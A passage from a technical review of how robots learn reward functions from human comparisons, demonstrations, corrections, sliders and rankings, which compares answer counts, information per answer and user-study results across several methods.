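On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 simulated answers matched a controller trained on the true reward. The 2017 method, rebuilt with a newer on-policy algorithm and given at least as many answers, did not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Manipulation took many more answers. PEBBLE was given 2,500 to 50,000 simulated answers on six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated arm opens drawers and presses buttons. At the contractors' pace, 50,000 answers would take 42 to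 69 hours.

Lee and colleagues also answered questions themselves. They taught a backflip with 50 answers, compared with the 900 used in 2017, and taught a four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200. The backflip figures aren't a controlled comparison because each team judged its own videos and used its own version of the simulated robot.

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reduced the number of answers needed on Meta-World by pretraining the reward model on other tasks. Their method searches for starting weights from which a few gradient steps give good predictions on any of those tasks. When answers about a new task arrive, it resets the network to these weights and adapts it to all the answers so far. General-purpose robot reward models extend the pretraining to recordings of many robots and tasks.

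Pretraining on old tasks cut the budget for each new task to between 200 and 2,500 simulated answers, a twentieth of PEBBLE's maximum, and the arm still succeeded nearly every time on almost all six tasks. The pretraining itself used 1.5 million comparisons, with 6,000 for each of 25 variations of ten old tasks. A computer could label these instantly because the old tasks already had reward functions. Where old tasks have no reward functions, Hejna and Sadigh suggest treating the behaviour of a controller trained for a task as better than that of controllers trained for other tasks. They expect pretraining to do worse than starting from scratch if the new task is very different from the old ones.

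Hejna and Sadigh needed so few answers that they could use real people. Teaching a simulated arm to close a window took 64 answers, and teaching it to close a door took 100. Two simpler tasks took fewer: 36 to move a point to a hidden goal, and 48 to do the same with a two-jointed arm. But pairs chosen for disagreement within the ensemble often looked identical to the person, so Hejna and Sadigh let people skip questions and chose half of the window and door questions at random. Errors also matter more when there are few answers. Among four people who taught the two-jointed arm, the arm's performance began to fall when fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

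### Gaussian processes: between linear rewards and networks

A linear reward takes relatively few answers to learn, but it can't represent every preference. If speed is its only feature, it is always highest at the slowest or the fastest speed, so it can't represent someone who wants a plate picked up at a moderate pace. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) keeps a short list of features but allows the reward to be any smooth function of them.

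A Gaussian process makes the smoothness assumption explicit through a kernel, which sets how closely the rewards of two trajectories are related:

k(ξ₁, ξ₂) = exp(−θd²)

Here d is the distance between the two lists of features, and θ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The full kernel has a further term that fixes the reward at zero for one reference trajectory, since only differences in reward affect the answers. At θ = 1, trajectories 0.1 apart have a similarity of 0.99, and trajectories 2 apart have a similarity of 0.02. An answer therefore changes the predicted reward of similar trajectories strongly and leaves the robot uncertain about distant ones. The robot can still choose its questions by using an approximate formula to compute information gain from this uncertainty.

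In simulations with up to 200 questions, a linear model learned faster when the true reward was linear, but the Gaussian process caught up. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process did better.

Bıyık and colleagues then had ten people teach a real Fetch arm a form of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets different scores, and the robot controlled only the speed and angle of its shot. After 15 answers, a Gaussian process with chosen questions predicted 74% of new answers correctly, against 62% for a linear reward and 62% for a Gaussian process with random questions. Each person answered only five test questions, so these figures mean 37 correct out of 50 against 31. The participants' ratings of the final shot, from 1 to 9, differed more, at 6.9 for the Gaussian process with chosen questions, 5.1 for the one with random questions and 3.4 for the linear reward.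 The game suited the Gaussian process, because a linear reward in speed and angle can never be highest for a target in the middle.

Two features are what make 15 answers enough. The computation becomes heavy as features are added, and a designer still has to choose them.

### A belief over part of a network

For a neural network, the belief that information gain requires is unwieldy. A Gaussian belief over 5,000 weights needs a table of 25 million covariances. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a belief over only 200 directions in which the weights can move together:

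θ = θ* + Az

Here θ is the full list of weights, θ* is a starting point, A holds the 200 directions, and z is the list of 200 numbers to be learned. The method has five steps:

1. Train the network briefly on eight answered comparisons and save 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
2. Extract the 200 main directions in which the snapshots vary, and take the final snapshot as θ*.
3. Start with a Gaussian belief about z, centred on zero.
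4. Draw 100 values of z, turn each into a complete network, and ask the comparison with the highest information gain.
5. Update the belief with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, and return to step 4.

The update moves the mean of z by K × (answer − p), where the answer is 1 or 0 and p is its predicted probability of being 1. The gain K is large for directions that are uncertain and affect the prediction. The filter treats the Bradley–Terry curve as a straight line near the current estimate. The slope of that line is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.05 when p is 0.95. Comparisons with p near 0.5 therefore change the reward most. Each update uses only the latest answer, so the network doesn't have to be retrained on earlier ones.

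Determining even 200 numbers to one part in ten would take about 660 perfect answers, and the method had 68, so its performance depends heavily on the choice of directions and the starting belief. However, the method still outperformed the alternatives without the eight initial answers, using randomly chosen directions instead.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated tasks, including making robots run, twirling a pen in a hand, and navigating a maze. The simulated people gave the wrong answer about 5 to 15% of the time. The method predicted new answers better than an ensemble and two other ways of representing uncertainty. It did about as well as a fourth, which samples the weights of the network's last layer, but took 12 minutes instead of 13 hours. Choosing questions by information gain made no significant difference compared with choosing them at random (p = 0.077).

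Active selection has had mixed results with neural networks. Lee and colleagues found that it helped on harder tasks but not on easy ones, and Hejna and Sadigh found a clear benefit in only some tasks. The ensemble in Zhou and Biyik's comparison gained significantly from active selection but still predicted answers less well than the subspace method.

None of the five methods predicted crowd-sourced answers from real people well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which a Gaussian belief, with its single peak, can't represent. The test doesn't rule out other explanations, such as careless answers or preferences that depended on something missing from the network's inputs.

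Zhou and Biyik also used recordings of five real WidowX arms moving objects around. Nobody had compared the trajectories, so they paired successful attempts with failed ones and labelled the success as preferred. Only three tasks had enough of both. The subspace method and last-layer sampling did best on this data. The reward model received the gripper's position and orientation and whether it was open, but not the object's position. It could therefore learn only which arm movements tend to accompany success, so it risked learning spurious correlations.

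### From a learned reward to a working robot

Even with a reward model, training the controller can take far more robot time than human time. On-policy learning needs fresh experience after every change to the controller. Christiano and colleagues ran each Atari game for 50 million time steps, which is about 930 hours of play at 15 steps per second. A simulator can run many copies at once and reset them instantly, but a real arm would need those hours in real time, and someone would have to put the mug back after each attempt.

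PEBBLE reduces the practice a robot needs by reusing past experience, although Lee and colleagues measured this only in simulation. Hejna and Sadigh trained controllers in simulation and transferred them to a real Franka arm. When reaching, the arm stopped on average about 6 cm from its goal, compared with 10 to 13 cm with PEBBLE. When pushing a block to two places, it missed by 19 cm and 6 cm. These errors were smaller than PEBBLE's but larger than their limits for success, 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing. When the reward has few features, the robot can skip training a controller and search directly for the trajectory with the highest reward, as in the mini-golf study.

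Zhou and Biyik used offline reinforcement learning, in which the learned reward scores every step in a log of past behaviour and the algorithm trains a controller from that log alone. The resulting controllers did as well as those trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. But all five reward-learning methods led to similar controllers, even though some had predicted the simulated answers much better than others. This is partly because offline learning can copy the expert and largely ignore the reward if the log contains only expert behaviour, in which case a good controller is weak evidence of a good reward model.

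### How many of the answers came from people

| Work | Simulated answers per task | Human answers per task | People who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 350 to 5,500 | 700 to 5,500 | Contractors and the authors |
| Lee and colleagues | 400 to 50,000 | 50 to 200 | The authors |
| Hejna and Sadigh | 200 to 2,500 | 36 to 100 | Four people familiar with robot learning |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Up to 200 | 15 | Ten study participants |
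| Zhou and Biyik | 68 in the main tests | An existing set of labels | Crowd workers |

Christiano and colleagues collected human answers for every task. The four later works report results for 57 combinations of task and type of answerer, excluding the three tasks labelled from recorded successes and failures. In 36 of these, the answerer was simulated. Of the 21 with human answers, 12 used the crowd-sourced labels that no method predicted well, and eight relied on the authors or on people who already knew the field. The remaining one is the mini-golf study. It is the only case in the five works where a reward learned from people's comparisons was then used to control a physical robot, and that reward was not a neural network.

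The counts are lower with simulated answerers than they would be with people, because simulated answerers compute the exact reward of both segments and can separate two clips that look identical on video. In the 2017 robotics tasks, a human answer was typically at least half as useful as a simulated one, and at most equally useful. At that rate, the 2,500 simulated answers for the hardest Meta-World task would correspond to as many as 5,000 human answers, or four to seven hours of work. The true figure could be higher, because the contractors' rate comes from an older method and Hejna and Sadigh found that people struggled with the close pairs their ensemble selected.

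## Do demonstrations, corrections, ratings or comparisons teach more per answer?

The answer counts so far are for comparisons, which carry at most one bit each. A rating from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), and a demonstration, which picks one path out of many, can carry more still. How much each kind of answer teaches in practice depends on how close it comes to its maximum. The survey *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021) found little discussion of how the kinds compare.

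### With unlimited answers, comparisons win

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian and colleagues ask what would remain undecided if a person gave every possible answer of one kind. They assume a linear reward and a teacher who never slips. Each answer then reduces to one or more inequalities:

w · [φ(better trajectory) − φ(worse trajectory)] ≥ 0

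The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form the feasible region, and its volume measures how ambiguous the reward still is.

Larian and colleagues prove that all possible comparisons together leave a smaller region of possible rewards than all possible demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. They rewrite the other kinds of feedback as comparisons. A demonstration means that the best path beats every other path from the same starting point, and a correction means that the new path beats the planned one from the same starting point. An emergency stop means that stopping beats carrying on. Someone who has answered every comparison has therefore already given all the information the other kinds could provide.

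Some comparisons also give information that the other kinds of feedback can't. Demonstrations show only the best paths, so they never rank two inferior ones. Corrections can rank inferior paths, but only if both start in the same place, whereas a comparison can rank a mug path that starts at the sink against one that starts at the cupboard. Rankings of inferior paths are useful when the best path isn't available. If someone's bag blocks it, the robot may have to choose between tilting the mug and carrying it over the keyboard, and a demonstration of the best path doesn't show which is better.

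Larian and colleagues' result supports comparisons less strongly than it seems to, because it assumes that the other feedback doesn't already imply every comparison. If the arm always starts from the same place, comparisons have no advantage over corrections. The proof also concerns complete sets of error-free answers and doesn't account for how many answers a set contains. With 100 possible paths from one starting point, a single demonstration identifies the best, while a complete set of comparisons covers 4,950 pairs.

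A second theorem applies to every kind of feedback. If no path at this table comes near the laptop, the robot can't learn how much the person cares about the laptop from any answer about this table, so the person also has to teach it in another layout. Larian and colleagues wrote an algorithm that picks the layouts in which to teach. Across two kinds of gridworld (simple simulated floor plans made of square cells), it needed an average of 4.9 layouts with demonstrations, 6.9 with corrections or comparisons, and 8.9 with emergency stops.

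### With few answers, demonstrations start ahead

A small version of the mug task shows why the order can reverse. Suppose the arm has only three possible paths, each scored on clearance from the laptop and uprightness. The tilted path scores (1, 0), the keyboard path (0, 1) and a compromise path (0.8, 0.8). Suppose also that the person makes no mistakes when answering. The table gives the expected information in bits from three requests, for three states of the robot's knowledge.

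| Request | Any weights possible | Both weights known to be positive | After a demonstration of the compromise path |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Show me the best path" | 1.49 | 1.21 | 0 |
| "Compromise or tilted?" | 1 | 0.62 | 0 |
| "Tilted or keyboard?" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the start, a demonstration teaches the most because it settles two comparisons at once. Part of that advantage comes from ruling out strange preferences, such as wanting the mug to pass over the laptop. If the robot already knows that the person values both clearance and uprightness, a demonstration is only slightly better than the best comparison. Asking for the same demonstration again adds no information, but asking the person to compare the two worse paths still adds a full bit.

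Larian and colleagues found a similar pattern in one small gridworld with two features. They gave a simulated learner 1 to 20 random pieces of one kind of feedback and repeated this 100 times. One demonstration was enough to make the feasible region very small. Comparisons began with a much larger region and came close to demonstrations only after about 15 answers, while corrections and emergency stops levelled off at far larger regions than either. The paper describes comparisons as overtaking demonstrations as the budget grows, but this is still a prediction from the theory, since demonstrations stay ahead in its measurements at every budget up to 20.

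The setup also favoured demonstrations, because they were flawless, while the comparisons used random pairs instead of the informative ones an elicitation method would choose. Random pairs did even worse in a second gridworld, which contained lava, because two random paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. Emergency stops taught more than comparisons there, since the simulated teacher tended to halt the robot just before it entered the lava, which carried by far the largest penalty.

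### DemPref: demonstrate first, then compare

The last column of the table is the idea behind DemPref, a method that Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced and Bıyık and colleagues later extended. The person first gives one or more demonstrations, which turn the robot's prior belief into a rough guess:

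P(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β_D w · Σφ(ξ_D)) × P(w)

Here Σφ(ξ_D) is the sum of the features of all the demonstrations, and β_D is a rationality coefficient for demonstrations alone. Bıyık and colleagues usually set it to 0.02, while their model of comparisons is equivalent to using a coefficient of 1. A given difference in reward therefore counts a fiftieth as much in a demonstration as in a comparison. The robot then refines its belief with comparisons, using the elicitation loop described earlier.

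The formula omits the denominator of the general choice formula, which sums over all the paths the person could have shown. This makes it easy to compute, but it can mislead the robot. If every path to the table scores high on some feature, the robot will still infer from the high score that the person values that feature. The effects of demonstrations also add up, so three with the same flaw shift the robot's belief three times as far in the wrong direction as one would.

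Palan and colleagues tested DemPref on simulated driving, a lunar lander and a simulated Fetch arm. A planner that knew the true reward produced the demonstrations. The robot learned the reward as well from one demonstration and 10 comparisons as from 30 comparisons alone in driving, 35 with the lander and 20 with the arm. One demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons.

Starting with three demonstrations was better than starting with none, but not always better than starting with one. Compared with one, three sped up learning with the lander and, at first, in driving, but slowed it with the arm. Palan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to quality, since good demonstrations are harder to produce for an arm.

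They also tried keeping the demonstration as an option in later questions. The person ranks it alongside two new trajectories, and the favourite carries over to the next question. This helped most when the original demonstration was poor. In that case, the robot in the driving task learned more from 10 of these questions than from 25 ordinary ones.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should always come first. A demonstration provides the same information whenever the person gives it, but if it comes first, the robot can use it to choose better questions. The argument is sound for a single question. Their proof for a series of questions, however, assumes that greedily chosen questions are at least as good as any other series, which greedy selection can't guarantee. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only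 slightly better, and leaving it out made a much bigger difference than changing the order.

### What happened when people gave the demonstrations

Fifteen people then taught a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used two systems. One learned from five demonstrations, and the other, DemPref, learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Palan and colleagues chose these amounts because the two sets of data taught a simulated learner about equally well. The four extra demonstrations therefore taught about as much as 15 comparisons, or roughly four comparisons per demonstration. In the arm simulation, by contrast, the first demonstration taught about as much as 10 comparisons.

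The two systems were no longer equal when real people used them. Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would rather use DemPref in future (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, a difficulty that the simulated demonstrations didn't include.

The robots that learned only from demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal. Several had learned too large a weight for avoiding the block. This did no harm in the training layout, but in one test layout the block was closer to the arm, and avoiding it outweighed reaching the goal. The theorem about layouts gives reason to expect this kind of failure, since all five demonstrations came from a single layout and could leave the trade-off between block and goal unsettled. DemPref's comparisons came from the same layout, but its robots had less trouble. Palan and colleagues suggest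 that comparisons may work better when training lacks variety, but they didn't test this separately.

Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.30), even though it required four fewer demonstrations from them. Some complained about waiting 45 seconds for each question, and one found it hard to tell what a comparison was about. Both problems arose partly because the robot chose its questions by volume removal and built the trajectories from scratch.

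Even a skilled demonstrator may show the robot behaviour they don't want it to copy. Bıyık and colleagues cite research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. A comparison avoids this problem because the person judges the robot's behaviour directly.

### What a push on the arm adds

A correction takes less skill than a demonstration because the robot is already doing most of the task. In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed treating a person's push on the robot as a purposeful action that reveals something about their objective. The rule described earlier changes the weights by α times the change in features between the planned path and the corrected one.

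For example, suppose the planned mug path scores 0.4 for closeness to the table and 0.9 for uprightness, and a push changes these scores to 0.7 and 0.8. If both weights start at 0.50 and α is 0.5, the weights become 0.65 and 0.45. The person probably didn't mean to tip the mug, so the version of the rule that updates one feature at a time would leave the uprightness weight at 0.50.

How much a corrective push teaches depends on what the robot assumes the person was choosing between. Larian and colleagues model a correction as a choice between the planned path and the corrected one, so it carries at most one bit of information. If the robot instead assumes the person chose from every possible displacement, the same push carries more, provided the person had those alternatives in mind.

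The two-path model also leads to a slightly different update. If p is the probability the robot already gave to the person preferring the corrected path, a gradient step on the Bradley–Terry likelihood with β = 1 is

new w = old w + α(1 − p)[φ(corrected path) − φ(planned path)]

In the example, p is 0.52, so the weights move about half as far as before. The step shrinks as the robot's predicted probability of the correction rises, whereas under the original rule the tenth push of the same kind moves the weights as far as the first.

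Both rules ignore when the person stepped in. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turns the timing into extra comparisons. If someone lets the arm run for six seconds and then intervenes, its behaviour was presumably acceptable at first and got worse. Wang therefore generates pairs from two sources:

- **Before the intervention:** each moment ranks above the one after it, so the value of the robot's behaviour falls until the person steps in. In an alternative version, the value rises to a peak first.
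- **After the intervention:** the corrected path ranks above the path the robot had planned, either as a whole or at 30 matching points along the way.

A small neural network learns a value function from these pairs. Wang used 876 corrections from 120 people who had supervised a Kinova arm as it picked up and placed objects. One test was to infer where the person wanted the object to go. The error was the divergence between the model's estimates and a target centred on the true goal, where 0 is a perfect match. Comparing whole paths gave an error of 0.70, and comparing them at 30 points reduced it to 0.07. Pairs from before the intervention gave 0.16, although they contain nothing about what the person did next.

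The other test was to predict how soon the person would intervene. The pairs from before the intervention did better on this test, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the 30-point pairs. A model that combined both sources performed well on both tests, including with people whose corrections it had not seen in training. However, it was not significantly better than the best single source on either test.

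One correction therefore contains more usable information than the change in the path. It still teaches less than 30 separate answers would, because the 30 pairs all come from the same movement and share its mistakes. The assumption about timing can also fail, for instance when someone looks up late and stops an arm that has been going wrong for a while. Wang trained the models with the true goals as targets and has not yet used the learned values to control a robot, so it is still unknown whether the extra pairs would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

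### Six kinds of feedback in equal numbers

Metz and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. Six involved walking, running or swimming, three involved highway driving, and one involved a robot arm sweeping an object into a hole. The dataset contained 10,000 items for each kind of feedback, and most were segments of up to 50 time steps from controllers at various stages of training.

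| Feedback | What the simulated person does | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores a segment from 1 to 10 | True reward |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two segments | True reward |
| Demonstration | Shows good behaviour from a given state | Expert policy |
| Correction | Replaces a segment with a better one from the same state | Expert policy |
| Description | Scores a group of similar states and actions | True reward |
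| Descriptive preference | Picks the better of two such groups | True reward |

An expert policy here is a controller that has already been trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. Metz and colleagues took the best attempt from four such experts and kept it only if it beat the original segment. Ratings and comparisons therefore follow the true reward exactly, while demonstrations and corrections are only as good as the experts, which are not optimal. Metz and colleagues call this mismatch the biggest limitation of their setup. However, few people could steer a simulated humanoid as well as these experts do.

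When feedback had no noise, no single kind was best in every environment. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best controllers, though demonstrations worked best in the swimming task. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced controllers as good as the experts. In others, including swimming and a four-legged walking task, every kind produced much worse controllers than training on the true reward did. Comparisons, the usual choice in this field, had no general advantage.

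The success of descriptions is hard to turn into practical advice. An algorithm produced them by sorting all the recorded states and actions into 10,000 groups and labelling each group with its average true reward. A person would have to look at a group of joint angles and motor commands and say how good it is. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect.

Metz and colleagues then added noise. For ratings, comparisons and descriptions, they disturbed the underlying reward, so comparisons between similar segments flipped most often. For demonstrations, they disturbed the recorded states and actions. As the noise increased, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost the most accuracy, while those from descriptions held up best. Rewards learned from demonstrations were less accurate to begin with and lost less accuracy. The noise often affected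 the controllers less than the rewards, and moderate noise sometimes improved the controllers, especially those trained with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the noise kept the network from overfitting to pairs that were almost equal.

These results depend on how the noise was matched across kinds of feedback. Random jitter in a recording is quite different from a person steering the arm into the wrong place. The demonstration model's task is also easy, because it only learns to rank expert behaviour above random behaviour, and jitter rarely makes the two hard to tell apart.

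Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how closely a learned reward tracked the true one and how well the resulting controller performed. In the four-legged task, the learned rewards tracked the true reward closely but trained poor controllers. In the humanoid task, they tracked it less closely, yet the controllers performed almost as well as the experts, particularly with demonstrations. This weak relationship affects how to read all the evidence on this question.

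A controller uses the reward only to find better behaviour, so a learned reward can have the wrong values and still steer the controller in the right direction. It can also be accurate on the recorded segments but wrong in the situations the controller reaches later. The size of the feasible region and the alignment scores in the DemPref simulations measure only how well the robot has learned the reward, so a method that scores better on them may not produce better behaviour. Wilde and colleagues found a similar gap between reward learning and behaviour in driving.

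Ten thousand answers is also far more than one person would give. At the pace of the contractors in the 2017 experiments, 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours. When Metz and colleagues reduced the number of answers, comparisons still performed relatively well, but the performance of ratings and descriptions dropped noticeably. That test was somewhat unfair to ratings and descriptions, because the rating scale and the groups still came from the full dataset.

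Using every kind of feedback at once did not solve the problem either. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single kind in one running task, but in a walking task it did no better than the six models did on average when used separately. In earlier trials, where corrections were the weakest kind of feedback, combinations without them did better than combinations with them.

### Which kind to ask for

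DemPref always collects demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. INQUIRE (Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2022) lets the robot choose the type of each query, based on how much information the answer would give and how much effort it would take. In the three-path example, suppose both weights are known to be positive and the goal is to gain the most bits per second. The robot should ask for a demonstration if that takes less than 1.2 times as long as a comparison. Once the person has demonstrated the compromise path, the robot should ask for a comparison, however quick another demonstration would be.

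Choosing between feedback types this way depends heavily on the robot's model of the person, especially for demonstrations, where the robot has to assume both what options the person could choose from and how well they can steer. If it assumes an expert but gets a beginner with a keyboard, it will ask for too many demonstrations. The best type also depends on how reliably the person gives each one.

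A first demonstration is usually worth asking for if the person can do the task through the available controls. In the simulated arm task, it replaced about 10 comparisons. If each comparison takes 33 seconds, as in the earlier mug example with batching, the demonstration saves time if it takes less than five and a half minutes. Each of the next four demonstrations replaced about four comparisons, so each would have to take less than about two minutes to save time. These figures come from a planner's demonstrations, and the user study suggests that a person's are worth less.

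After that, comparisons are the better choice when the robot needs to settle specific trade-offs. They are also better from the start when the person can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it. The pairs need careful selection, since random ones often miss the differences that matter. Corrections suit a robot that already works mostly right, because the person acts only when something goes wrong and the timing of the push is also informative. Emergency stops suit a narrower set of tasks, those where one kind of failure outweighs everything else.

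The case for ratings is weaker. Ratings can carry more information per answer than comparisons and can show that two options are both bad, but they lost accuracy under noise and did worse when there were fewer of them. A robot can also learn from several kinds of feedback at once, as Mehta and Losey's unified method does with demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. None of these experiments timed the same people giving all four kinds of feedback on the same task, so any ranking by minutes of human time still relies on simulated teachers.

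## Can a richer answer replace many simple ones?

Someone who has just watched a robot move a mug along two 15-second paths usually knows more than which path they prefer. They may also know that it was far better, or that the other path came too close to the laptop. An ordinary comparison records only the preference. A richer question can collect the rest with no extra viewing, though the person has to think harder.

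The table shows the most that one answer can reveal, which is log₂ of the number of possible answers.

| Question | Clips to watch | Possible answers | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Which is better, or are they about equal? | 2 | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| How much better, on a slider with 21 positions? | 2 | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| Which is better, and which of seven features decided it? | 2 | 14 | 3.8 bits |
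| Which is better on each of five named aspects? | 2 | 32 | 5 bits |
| What is the order of these four? | 4 | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| What is the order of these six? | 6 | 720 | 9.5 bits |

Real answers provide less information because people are imprecise and the parts of a rich answer often overlap. Each richer question also requires another assumption about the person.

### "About equal" and sliding scales

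Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the choice between two trajectories with a slider. It runs from −1 (strongly prefer B) through 0 (no preference) to 1 (strongly prefer A). They model the position a person intends as

position = [R(A) − R(B)] / (α × δ), limited to the range from −1 to 1

Here δ is the largest reward gap between any two paths the robot could take. This person pushes the slider all the way once the gap between the two paths being compared reaches a fraction α of δ, where α is between 0 and 1. In the robot's model, people miss their intended position by a normally distributed amount, and the slider then snaps to the nearest notch. The slider in the study had 21 notches. With only three, the same model describes a comparison with an "about equal" option.

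If a person who makes no errors chooses A over B, the robot learns only that A's reward is at least as high as B's. If the person instead sets a slider somewhere short of its ends, the robot also learns the size of the gap relative to α × δ, which leaves far fewer weights possible. Wilde and colleagues prove that when the person makes no errors, the robot's worst possible error is never larger with the slider than with a choice on the same questions.

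However, the meaning of a slider position depends on α. Take the three mug paths from the last section, scored on clearance and uprightness: tilted (1, 0), keyboard (0, 1) and compromise (0.8, 0.8). Suppose someone compares the tilted and keyboard paths and puts the slider halfway towards the tilted one. If α is 1, they weight clearance 1.5 times as heavily as uprightness. If α is 0.5, they weight it only 1.19 times as heavily. The robot therefore learns α along with the weights, which works only if the person's scale stays the same. If someone sees a terrible path and then uses the ends of the slider less, their preferences will seem to have changed.

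In a simulated driving task with ten features and little noise (a standard deviation of 0.1), the robot learned more from ten slider answers than from 20 three-way answers. This held whether the questions were chosen by information gain, by maximum regret or at random. Real people were less precise. Based on a pilot with three people, Wilde and colleagues settled on a noise level of 0.35, more than a sixth of the slider's length. At that level, if all intended positions are equally likely, a slider answer gives about 0.9 bits of information about the intended position, compared with about 0.7 for a three-way answer and 0.5 for a plain choice. The slider's advantage is therefore much smaller than the table suggests.

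In two user studies, with 18 and 14 people, participants taught a Fetch robot to serve a drink by giving ten slider answers and ten three-way answers. Rewards learned from the slider predicted new slider answers much better than rewards learned from three-way answers (p < 0.001). In the second study, the log-likelihood of ten new answers was −28.8 with the slider and −46.0 with three-way answers. If these are natural logarithms, assigning equal probability to all 21 slider positions would score −30.4, only slightly worse than the slider's result.

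Participants did not rate the robot's final behaviour significantly higher after using the slider (4.5 against 4.2 out of 5 in the second study), and they found the slider harder to use (3.6 against 4.6 for ease). Ratings above 4 left little room for improvement, and Wilde and colleagues suspect that a harder task would show a difference.

### Rankings

To interpret a ranking, the robot usually assumes that the person picks the best trajectory, then the best of the rest, and so on, each time by the noisy-rational formula. This is the Plackett–Luce model:

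P(ξ₁ first, ξ₂ second, …, ξₖ last) = ∏ᵢ exp(R(ξᵢ)) / [exp(R(ξᵢ)) + … + exp(R(ξₖ))]

For three paths with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the chance that a person ranks them in the correct order is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. The model assumes that people choose fourth and fifth place as carefully as first.

Ranking six trajectories takes as much viewing as three separate pairwise comparisons, but it can yield up to 9.5 bits of information, while the three comparisons yield at most 3. However, sorting six items can take ten pairwise judgements, which the person makes in their head, so ranking reduces viewing time more than it reduces the number of decisions.

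Rankings can also reveal opposing groups that no number of pairwise comparisons would. Suppose half a household ranks three mug paths A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, and the robot doesn't know who is answering. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were guessing. The rankings show two opposite groups, neither of which puts B first.

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, use rankings to learn several rewards at once, along with the share of answers that comes from each. In theory, rankings of K trajectories guarantee that the robot can eventually distinguish up to ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋! rewards, so the guarantee for two rewards requires rankings of at least six trajectories. In simulations with two rewards and 15 rankings, the two-reward model improved with more answers, while a model that assumed a single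 reward didn't.

In user studies by Myers and colleagues, 24 people taught a simulated lander two different tasks, and 26 people worked in pairs to teach a Fetch robot which shelf a banana belongs on. Choosing the ranking questions by information gain cut the number needed by about 35% for the lander and 10% for the Fetch, compared with choosing them at random. The studies didn't compare rankings with pairwise comparisons, so they don't show whether a ranking saves a person time. Each person who taught the lander ranked 40 sets of six clips, 240 in all. Myers and colleagues warn that separating many rewards might take too long.

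Longer rankings also make near ties more likely. If four trajectories look the same, all 24 orders are equally likely and the answer gives no information about the person's preferences. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by drawing many candidates from a region of promising behaviour, grouping them into four clusters and showing the centre of each. The region moves towards whatever the person ranks highly.

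In simulations with 100 users and 30 rankings each, standard information gain learned the reward more accurately with 4 or 8 features, while the clustering method was more accurate with 16 or 32. The clustering method showed users better trajectories for every number of features tested. Information gain selects options that tie under the robot's current estimate of the reward, so as the estimate improves, the options become mediocre and the user sees no progress.

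### Asking for the reason

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, followed each comparison with a second question: which feature was most responsible for the preference? If higher values of every feature are better, their model of the answer is

P(person names feature f | w) = exp(β_f w_f |Δφ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β_f wᵢ |Δφᵢ|)

Here Δφ_f is the difference between the two trajectories on feature f, and β_f is a rationality coefficient for this kind of question. People are most likely to name a feature that they care about and that differs greatly between the two trajectories. The robot multiplies the probability of the feature answer by the usual probability of the comparison.

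A person's reason for a choice can be informative even when the choice isn't. Suppose one mug path is better than the other on both clearance and uprightness, by 1 on each. Someone who cares only about the laptop and someone who cares only about spills will both tend to choose it, so the choice yields 0 bits about which concern the person has. But if the person names the laptop as the reason, the robot's belief in the laptop hypothesis rises from 0.50 to 0.73 at β_f = 1.

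In a small pilot, people also answered comparisons more reliably when a feature question came with them. The estimated β rose from 1.6 to 5.65. For two trajectories whose rewards differ by 0.5, this raises the chance of choosing the better one from 69% to 94%. Basu and colleagues note that this may be because their method selected pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to compare. Most participants thought the feature questions themselves had helped.

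Ten people then taught a simulated car how to drive, using 20 plain comparisons and 20 that included the feature question. When they compared the two learned driving styles in ten new scenes, they chose the one learned with feature questions 74% of the time. This is good evidence that the reason adds information to a comparison, but weaker evidence that it saves effort, because the richer method collected up to twice as many answers.

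For the method to work, people must be able to understand the features and tell which one influenced their choice. Basu and colleagues let participants answer "I don't know". In a simulation with one true reward, this option raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.8 that the robot assigned to nearly correct weights. The robot learned much less when it also tried to predict who would skip which question, and the paper does not settle why.

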